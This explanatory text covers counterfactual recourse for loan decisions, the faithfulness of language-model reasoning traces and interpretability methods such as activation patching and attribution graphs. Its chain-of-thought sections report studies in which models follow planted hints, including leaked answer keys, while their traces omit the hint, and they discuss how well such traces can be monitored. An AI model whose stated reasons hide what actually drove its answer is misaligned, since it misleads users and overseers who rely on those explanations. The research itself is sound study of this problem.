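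Günther and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether people have a high income. They found that someone who worked slightly more hours than the counterfactual specified got the unfavourable prediction again. The user cannot tell from the counterfactual alone whether the model behaves like this.

They also proved that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative in the sense described earlier, meaning that it rules out almost nothing about how the model treats other people. Monotonicity in one feature does not fix this, because it covers only a line of cases, and a randomly chosen person almost never falls exactly on it. Either kind of stability makes the counterfactual informative.

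### Ranges instead of single points

An interval counterfactual gives a lower and an upper bound for each feature, such that any combination of values within those bounds would lead to approval. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) credit Maragno and colleagues with a 2024 method for generating these bounds. They also tested the resulting explanations on people, as a later section describes.

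For the bank's formula, a range is safe if its worst combination is safe, which means that

2 × lowest income + lowest savings ≥ 0

"An income of at least 0.5 and savings of at least −1" meets this condition. The applicant now has to raise her income by 1.5 instead of 1.25, but she would still get the loan if her savings fell by 0.5.

Ranges are easy to read from a single decision tree. Each answer on the path to an approval sets a limit on one feature, and together the limits form a box. Günther and colleagues find who else could use the same advice by shifting the approval box back by the size of the advised change and keeping the part that overlaps the box that led to the refusal.

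They did this for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree had refused an applicant with no savings, and the counterfactual was to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. The box showed that this was guaranteed to work only if the applicant did not also open a checking account, a condition that would be hard to guess. In another tree, which predicted income, the advice was to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week, and the box did not extend to people with more education than a master's. These limits are cautious, because a neighbouring branch of the tree may also give a favourable answer. A person who crosses a limit loses the guarantee but may still get the favourable answer.

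The box may also be tiny, but the bank should still report it, because an applicant who sees how narrow it is can decide not to spend two years aiming for it.

### When the bank retrains the model

Ranges allow for changes in the applicant's circumstances, but the model can change too. Suppose that while she is following the advice, the bank adopts the analyst's formula, which is almost exactly as accurate as the old one.

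| Change she made | Score under the old formula | Score under the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| Income +1.0 and savings +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Income +1.25 | 0 | −0.625 |
| Savings +2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Income +1.67 | 0.83 | 0 |

The two least demanding pieces of advice no longer work. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proved a trade-off between how demanding advice is and how likely a model update is to invalidate it, and found that updates could also invalidate causal advice. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) then introduced ROAR, an algorithm designed to find advice that will still work after the model changes. The paper tested ROAR on lending and education data, with model changes caused by data corrections, the passage of time or data from a different place.

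Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give the usual definition of such robust advice. It is the nearest x′ for which

probability that M′ approves x′ ≥ p

where M′ is a model drawn at random from the possible replacements, and p is the required level of safety. If the bank is equally likely to use either formula, income +1.25 satisfies a p of 0.5, and income +1.67 satisfies a p of 1. The result depends on which replacements count as possible. Some methods include every model whose parameters are close to the current ones, and Ganesh and colleagues show that this can include bad models, which makes the advice stricter than it needs to be.

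They also argue that robustness has a drawback that earlier researchers missed. Different models agree most about cases that resemble many past approvals, and these mostly reflect the majority of applicants. Robust advice therefore pushes everyone towards the majority's way of qualifying. In experiments on 39 datasets, Ganesh and colleagues found that this leaves people with fewer options and widens disparities between groups.

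The applicant has to do the extra work only because the definition assumes that the bank may pick any replacement model. Ganesh and colleagues propose that the bank share this work by choosing a model under which the advice it has already given still holds. A bank updating its model usually has many candidates that are about equally accurate. In the loan example, the bank could keep the old formula without losing any accuracy.

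This will not always be possible. If the economy changes and the old model starts approving people who cannot repay, the bank has good reason to replace it. Wachter and colleagues suggested two more direct protections. The bank could judge a returning applicant by the model that first refused her, or promise her the loan by contract if she meets the stated terms within a fixed period. A promise with a deadline seems fairest, because the bank controls when the model changes and can limit its risk by choosing the length of the period. If the bank won't make such a promise, it should tell her that the advice applies only to the current formula and may not hold when she reapplies.

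## Asking a language model why it answered as it did

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, which reads each application as text and writes "approve" or "refuse". The applicant can now ask the model why it refused her. She will get a fluent reply, perhaps "Your income is below average and your savings are low", but she no longer has the formula's weights to check it against.

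A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running all the text so far through its network once, which gives a probability for every possible next token. When a user asks the model why it refused a request, the reply comes from the same process as the refusal. Nothing in that process ensures that the reply describes the computation behind the refusal.

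### Three texts that can pass for an explanation

A reasoning trace, which researchers often call a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Users can get one by asking the model to think step by step. Developers also train models to write long traces by rewarding correct final answers. Each token of the trace becomes part of the input for everything after it, so the trace can influence the answer. But the question is also part of that input, and a detail in the question can influence the answer without appearing in the trace.

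Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5 and 12. In its written reasoning, the model wrongly gives the third side as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 a few lines later without comment. Its answer of 30 is right, but a reader who used the stated length of 16 would have got 33.

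Many products show a summary of the trace instead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show users what appear to be summaries and do not release the traces, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary can drop the hesitation and self-correction in a trace and add unsupported claims. If a trace wavered between approving and refusing the applicant, its summary could give one confident reason for refusing her.

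When someone asks a model to justify an answer it has already given, its input is the question and the answer, and it continues with text that fits both. A different model can also write the justification. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 wrote arguments for the answers of DeepSeek-R1, whose computation it could not observe. Both R1's traces and V3's justifications made people accept more answers, right or wrong, as a later section describes.

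Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, using methods covered in a later section, and compared this with the model's own description. The model added the numbers partly by a kind of lookup, with internal features for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Schoolbooks describe addition this way, so the training text probably contained many such descriptions.

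Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful trace:

- **Causal relevance:** the steps matter to the answer. If a step could be replaced by its opposite without changing the answer, it is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the written reasons and not from something else that they cover up.
- **Completeness:** the trace includes every critical cause, though not every internal calculation.
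- **Soundness:** the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Soundness is an odd requirement, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues partly concede this. For the applicant, completeness matters most. If the model counted her postcode against her, a trace that mentioned only her income and savings could be accurate about both and still omit the one thing she could challenge.

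Researchers often skip these checks. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on traces, and 21.7 per cent relied on the trace as an account of the model's computation. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

### Planting a hint in the question

It is hard to find out what caused a language model's answer, so researchers add a cause of their own and check whether the trace mentions it:

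1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different, wrong option, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. They keep the case only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the trace from the second run acknowledges the hint, usually by having another language model read it.

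The score is then

faithfulness rate = kept cases with an acknowledgement ÷ all kept cases

If 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 12 of their traces acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgement rate is 40 per cent.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the problem. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researchers wrote prompts whose worked examples always had the correct option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

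*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

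Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, which made 41,832 runs. The five kinds that consisted of added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to a model's size. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

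| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

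Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Anthropic's. He suggests that the rates may differ because his hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The difference in judging may matter a great deal, because when Young rescored the same cases with keyword rules and a panel of three language models, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and scoring method produced it.

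A model may acknowledge the hint in its trace but not in its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for words connected with the hint. Among 10,506 changed answers, 55.4 per cent had such words only in the trace, 32.4 per cent in both, 0.5 per cent only in the final answer and 11.8 per cent in neither. Young found a similar gap and concluded that models systematically suppress the information. This conclusion is too strong, because a final answer is usually much shorter than the trace and has to omit most of it. Still, a person who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

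### The newest models

Anthropic stated in its documentation for several Claude models that the hint test no longer worked, because the models had largely stopped following hints. Redwood Research's *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) checked this on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. For each of six hints, every model answered all 198 questions on a graduate-level science test, and most also answered 250 or 500 general questions. Every model still followed wrong hints, though Claude models did so less often than in the original study. Fable 5 followed them most often of the ten Claude models. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mentioned the hints.

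On all thirty models, the traces acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the test itself. A model may give the answer in a correct hint because it worked that answer out on a second attempt, in which case there is no influence to acknowledge. After the researchers dropped every question that a model got right at least once in five more attempts without a hint, the gap was still 19 points.

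The researchers could read only summaries for the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, so an omission could come from the model or the summary. The difference matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem, but hardly to the applicant, who would see only the summary.

Real influences are rarely as obvious as a professor's opinion on a multiple-choice question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted information about the user's preferences. In one scenario, a user asks about a county vote on resettling refugees, and other text indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. The researchers put that text either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a search of the user's e-mails, and either stated the preference or left the model to infer it.

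They tested 15 models on 5,000 such prompts and 100 prompts without a preference. Between 43 and 58 per cent of the answers followed the preference, depending on the condition. On every model, the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the preference came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer it. The researchers combined the two rates:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

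If half the answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of the traces for those answers record it, the unrecorded influence is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent. Unrecorded influence was higher for tools than for user messages on all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Instructing models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference on seven models, but on four of them mainly because the traces became worse at recording the influence of user messages.

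This is a problem for the bank, because its language model would probably fetch the applicant's file through a tool. If the file contained her postcode and a few old e-mails, the model would have to infer from them whether she was poor, and traces record the least when the model has to do this.

### Whether an omission is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network does many calculations in parallel, so any account of them in ordinary sentences must leave things out. They replaced traces that had failed the hint test with three dots and asked the model for its answer again. In one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, this changed about 20 to 40 per cent of the answers when the hint was a professor's opinion, so those traces had affected the result. The hint can also act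 through the trace, by pushing each step slightly towards the hinted option.

They also measured the chance that at least one of several traces mentions the hint. If c of n sampled traces mention it, the chance for k traces is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the chance for Gemma-3-4b reached nearly 90 per cent at 16 traces. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, more attempts barely helped.

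This is weaker support than it looks, because if each trace had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention about 89 per cent of the time. The applicant gets only one explanation, which would leave out the hint about seven times in eight. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an incomplete trace may contain true steps. But if the omitted factor reversed the decision, calling the explanation incomplete does not make it more useful to her. An auditor, however, could sample many traces and read them all.

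### When the model needs the trace

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests asking why a model would mention anything in its trace. Training for correct answers encourages a model to write down intermediate results that it cannot compute in a single pass, but not to mention that a professor's opinion influenced it, because doing so does not help it find the answer. On this view, a trace should be most informative when the model cannot do the task without it.

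METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this idea with difficult maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, added clues to the answers, some of which were puzzles in themselves. Because the models had failed without clues, a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to work out without writing a reasoning trace. METR found only three of these runs in which the trace plausibly omitted both the steps for working out the clue and any mention of using it.

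That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the trace attributes the calculation to a dream, then correctly works out 16 and 23. METR counts this trace as faithful in the relaxed sense because it contains the full calculation. Under the stricter definition, which requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The relaxed definition is useful to a developer looking for signs of misbehaviour, since the calculation reveals the clue. It is much less useful to the applicant, because an explanation with the right figures and a false source could lead her to check the wrong record. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably.

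Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran a similar comparison on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 60 science questions each. The simple hint was an answer in the question's metadata. A complex hint might be "(X + D) mod 4", where A counts as 0, B as 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the result is 26 mod 4, which is 2, or option C.

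With simple hints, every model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint at a rate above chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. The experiment cannot show whether the models were unable to follow a complex hint without mentioning it, or whether writing out the reasoning made them less likely to follow it.

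Models also need a trace for fewer tasks as they improve. Most of the models needed one to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well without it. The bank's formula involves one doubling and one addition, so a current model could probably apply it, or add a penalty for postcode, without writing a trace. Loan decisions of this kind are among the tasks for which traces are least reliable.

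Even an informative reasoning trace helps only a reader who can judge it. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's reasoning about security flaws in it, that model's answer and the correct answer. The jury labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. On analyses by the smallest model tested, the jury agreed with the human labels 42 per cent of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched them 53 per cent of the time.

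### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

A hint test examines a cause that the researchers added, whereas Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test content already in the question. They use a second language model to list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed at a time. They then measure how much each change shifts the tested model's answers and how often its explanations cite that concept as a reason.

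For the bank's language model, the results might look like this:

| Concept changed | Shift in refusal rate | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 points | 95% |
| Savings | 20 points | 70% |
| Postcode | 30 points | 2% |

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two columns, here about 0.5. The rows are more useful than the score, because they show that postcode has more effect than savings and almost never appears in an explanation. The test can also catch the opposite error, where explanations cite something that has no effect, which a hint test cannot do. Matton and colleagues found that explanations left out the influence of social bias on some questions and misstated which evidence had influenced answers to medical ones. The test's weak point is the rewriting, because the second model may change more than the intended concept, or too little, as when it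 alters the postcode but leaves the street name.

Counterfactual simulatability tests whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to altered questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring precision, the share of these predictions that are right, and generality, the variety of questions the explanation covers. Suppose the explanation for the refusal is "Your income was below average". A reader would predict a refusal for someone with an income of −0.2 and savings of 1. But if the language model followed the bank's old formula, that person would score 0.6 and get the loan. The explanation "Your income was too low for your savings to make up for it" would lead to better predictions.

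In those 2023 experiments, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had low precision, and explanations that people found plausible were not reliably more precise. Zaman and Srivastava point out that an explanation can also pass the test while omitting a cause, if the reader can predict the answer without knowing about that cause. A later section covers such tests with people.

### Training a model to describe itself

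Asking a model about itself is worthwhile only if its answers are more accurate than an outsider's guess. Researchers call this advantage privileged access, and test for it by comparing what a model says about itself with what another model says about it after seeing the same evidence.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples of it. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it drew on information that was not in its training examples. The method worked for simple tasks but failed for more complex ones.

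Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied a question closer to the applicant's. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as loans or flats using randomly generated weights for each attribute, without stating the weights in words. The models could report the weights with some accuracy. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common knowledge about what people want in a flat. Further training on accurate reports improved the models' reports about other decisions.

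In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe their internal features and the influence of particular words in the input. A model generally described itself better than another model did, even a more capable one. But the descriptions used as correct answers in training came from existing interpretability methods, so a model could learn those methods' errors too.

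None of this shows that an ordinary model's reply to "Why did you refuse me?" is accurate, since the models studied were specially trained and the researchers could check their reports. The bank can do a similar check by running the application many times with a different postcode and comparing the refusal rates.

The bank can also give the language model a smaller role. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a program and the program computes the answer. The bank's model could extract an income of −1 and savings of −0.5 from the application and pass them to the old formula, which would make the explanation of the score exact. The model might still misread the application, but the applicant could catch that by comparing the two figures with her own records.

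## Tracing a decision through a model's internal computation

A bank that runs its own language model can change a value inside the model and see how the output responds, whereas it cannot set an applicant's income and watch how the rest of her life responds. The model produces its output through a long chain of calculations, and software can pause the chain anywhere, read a number, overwrite it and let the remaining calculations continue. In the terms of Pearl's do-operator, the bank has all the equations and can carry out any intervention. But it needs the model's parameters for this, and a bank that pays a supplier for access over the internet can usually change only the text it sends.

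Suppose the bank has changed the postcode in some applications, rerun the model and found that postcode affects refusals. Overwriting values inside the model may show how. The model might use postcode to estimate income, or it might respond to the location directly, and a developer would fix those two faults differently.

### Copying a state from one run into another

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's list separately. A token's list after a given layer is an internal state.

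Activation patching means copying an internal state from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To find where the model deals with the landmark, a researcher can do the following:

1. Choose a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in".
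2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save its internal states.
3. Run it on the Louvre prompt and measure how far "Rome" leads "Paris". The lead is the difference between their logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.
4. Run the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite one state with the saved one from the Colosseum run.
5. Measure the lead again, then repeat with other states.

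Say "Rome" leads by 3.0 on the Colosseum prompt and by −1.0 on the Louvre prompt, where "Paris" is ahead. Copying one state across brings the lead to 2.0. The share of the effect that this state restores is

(patched lead − altered lead) ÷ (original lead − altered lead) = (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%

So most of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks passes through that state. Unlike feature shares, which add up to a score, these percentages need not add up to 100, because a state late in the chain already contains information passed on by earlier states.

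The second prompt determines what the researcher can find. With the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", she would find where the model represents the language of the prompt. Comparing two loan applications that differ only in postcode would not show how the model handles income. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results could also change with the measure used and the way the prompt was altered.

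So does the direction of copying. Imagine two language models that have learned the cut-off rules of the strict and lenient banks. The strict bank refuses anyone with low income or low savings, and the lenient bank refuses only people with both. In each model, one state records low income and another records low savings. The researcher runs each model on the refused applicant, who is low on both, and on an approved applicant who is low on neither, then copies one of the two states across:

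| Direction of copying | Strict bank | Lenient bank |
|---|---|---|
| From the refused run into the approved run | Refusal appears | Nothing changes |
| From the approved run into the refused run | Nothing changes | Refusal disappears |

Copying a state into the approved run tests whether that state is enough to cause a refusal, while copying into the refused run tests whether the refusal depends on that state. A researcher who tried only one direction would conclude that neither state mattered for one of the banks.

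Some networks also have backup components that take over when researchers disrupt the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. At that rate, a component that adds 2.0 to the lead would seem to add only 0.6.

### Finding parts that people can read

Patching shows where information passes, but not what the numbers mean. People can rarely interpret the numbers one at a time, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

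A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few components from a very large set. Researchers train it to minimise

error in rebuilding the state + λ × penalty for active components

Raising λ leaves fewer components active, and many of them match something a person would recognise. Researchers call these components features, but they are not inputs like income, so "internal feature" is a safer name.

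To label an internal feature, people usually look at the passages of text on which it is most active. If these are all about Houston, the Alamo and the Rio Grande, they might call it "Texas". This label is a judgement and can be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) could check some labels exactly by running a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text alone. For example, they had labelled one feature as being for any sum that ends in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

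Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what an MLP layer does to a state instead of rebuilding the state. The resulting replacement model computes with internal features instead of neurons. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features, about 235 of which were active on an average token.

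An attribution graph shows how the active internal features lead from one prompt to one output. Each arrow carries a number:

contribution of A to B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

If A has an activity of 3 and the connection has a strength of 0.5, A contributes 1.5. The researchers freeze the attention patterns and some other parts of the calculation at their values for that prompt. The contributions to an internal feature then add up to its total input, just as the applicant's −2 and −0.5 add up to her score of −2.5.

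A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so software removes the parts with little influence on the output. People then group internal features with similar roles.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state and then its capital, or repeated an association between Dallas and Austin from its training text.

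In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate a group of features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates a group that promotes naming a capital city. The Texas and capital groups together activate a group that promotes "Austin", and the model outputs that word. The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model appears to use both routes at once.

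The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues had to test it on the original model. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its activity to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but barely affected the group for naming a capital, and the model gave the capital of a different state. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model gave words that were not capitals.

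In their most convincing test, they ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which internal features represented California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before the tests, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. But some of the agreement inside the network is automatic, because their method holds the values in the earlier layers fixed during the test. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

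Others have since found the same steps in other models. Arora, Wu and colleagues found them in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with publicly available weights (*ADAG*, 2026). Patel, Zhang and Hu gave the small model Gemma-2-2B 100 questions of this kind about American states and countries (*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, 2026). In 97 of the resulting graphs, their software found a group for the middle step. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely.

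Ameisen and colleagues also produced the trace of 36 + 59 from the previous section. One path finds the last digit while others estimate the size of the total. When they suppressed the internal features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The trace correctly shows the separate paths, but it does not predict every result.

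### What a trace leaves out

Published traces are mostly successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does.

Part of the gap comes from the replacement model. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used for development, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for only 50 per cent of test prompts. To make a graph match the original model exactly, the researchers add error nodes, which stand for everything the transcoder failed to reproduce. These nodes affect later steps, but nobody can interpret them. In one case, the model refused a request for password-stealing software disguised with misspellings and scattered capital letters. Nearly everything in the graph for the disguised words was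 an error node, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

A smaller graph is easier to read but leaves out more of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues score completeness from 0 to 1, according to how much of the important input to each part of the graph comes from internal features people can inspect. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. Their default setting cut the graph to 55 nodes, which lowered the score to 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

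Freezing the attention patterns hides another part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In the graph, the answer "B" led back to the letter B in the question, but not to anything that showed how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model seems to pick out the correct option through attention, which the graph takes as given. A graph of a loan decision could have the same gap if the decision depended on which line of a long file the model attended to. A follow-up on Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, added attention to the graphs but left many questions about it open.

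The graphs also omit features that stayed inactive, even when their inactivity affected the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of features that causes it to respond that it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress this group. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to explain why that group was inactive, but a standard graph omits it.

Finally, the replacement model may reach the right output by a different route than the original model. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects, which were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. An arrow between neighbouring steps is therefore better evidence than a long path across the network.

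### Testing a hypothesis about the computation

Another approach, causal abstraction, checks whether a network follows a short algorithm that a researcher has written down. The researcher maps each step of the algorithm to some part of the network. The mapping is good if changing a step has the same effect as changing the matching part. Karimi thinks a large network needs this kind of simplified account.

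Suppose a researcher thinks that the bank's language model doubles income, adds savings and approves any total of 0 or more. She believes she has found the state that stores the doubled income. To test this, she uses two applicants from earlier examples:

| Applicant | Doubled income | Savings | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | Refused |
| Second | 2 | −3 | −1 | Refused |
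| First, with the second's doubled income | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Approved |

She runs the language model on the first applicant but replaces the suspected state with the one from the second applicant's run. If her account is right, the model should now write "approve", although it refused both applicants. If the state stored only the final decision, the model would still refuse.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

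Networks rarely store a quantity in its own few neurons, so researchers often train a function that transforms the network's internal state to separate the quantity from the rest. Most researchers allow only linear functions, which compute each new number as a weighted sum of the old ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible function is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task maps perfectly onto every network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that the network has enough layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

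They then tested this on the task of completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible enough function, they matched their algorithm to the models with 100 per cent accuracy, even when the models' parameters were random numbers. An untrained model cannot do the task, so the perfect match did not show that the model used the algorithm. The model's states still contained information about the sentence, and the trained function could compute the answer from it.

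The theorem proves that a perfect mapping exists, but not that researchers could learn one from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Still, the experiment shows that a high score alone is weak evidence. Linear functions are a much better test because they came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. Researchers should also report the same method's score on an untrained network.

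Linear functions may not always be enough. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable in a non-linear form, although researchers had found non-linear storage in small networks. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. So if a linear test fails, the network may still use the algorithm but store its steps in a form the test cannot find.

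### Several accounts of the same network

Several incompatible accounts of the same network's computation can pass even strict tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They began by looking for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right outputs with everything else removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They also worked in reverse, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted the network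 perfectly, with 159 perfect mappings in total.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of neurons per layer from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest account still left more than one. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

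These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not occur in larger networks. They argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at larger scales should have to show that. The result resembles the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data, except that here many explanations fit the same model.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. All the perfect circuits give the same outputs, so the choice between them doesn't affect whether changing an input changes the decision. It matters little to a refused applicant whether the network doubled her income and then added her savings, or added the two and then added her income again. It matters more to a developer who wants to remove one step without damaging others, because she might edit the wrong part. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers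 could require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. The Dallas trace meets that standard at least for the swaps Lindsey and colleagues tried, though other descriptions of the same steps might meet it too.

### What a trace costs and who can follow it

In 2025, Anthropic estimated that each trace took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Much of that time goes into labelling and grouping internal features. Patel and colleagues gave this job to a language model, which cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. A researcher takes one to two hours. In automated tests, the model's groups were at least as easy to interpret as people's. For arithmetic, however, its labels were too coarse to show the separate paths that researchers had already found.

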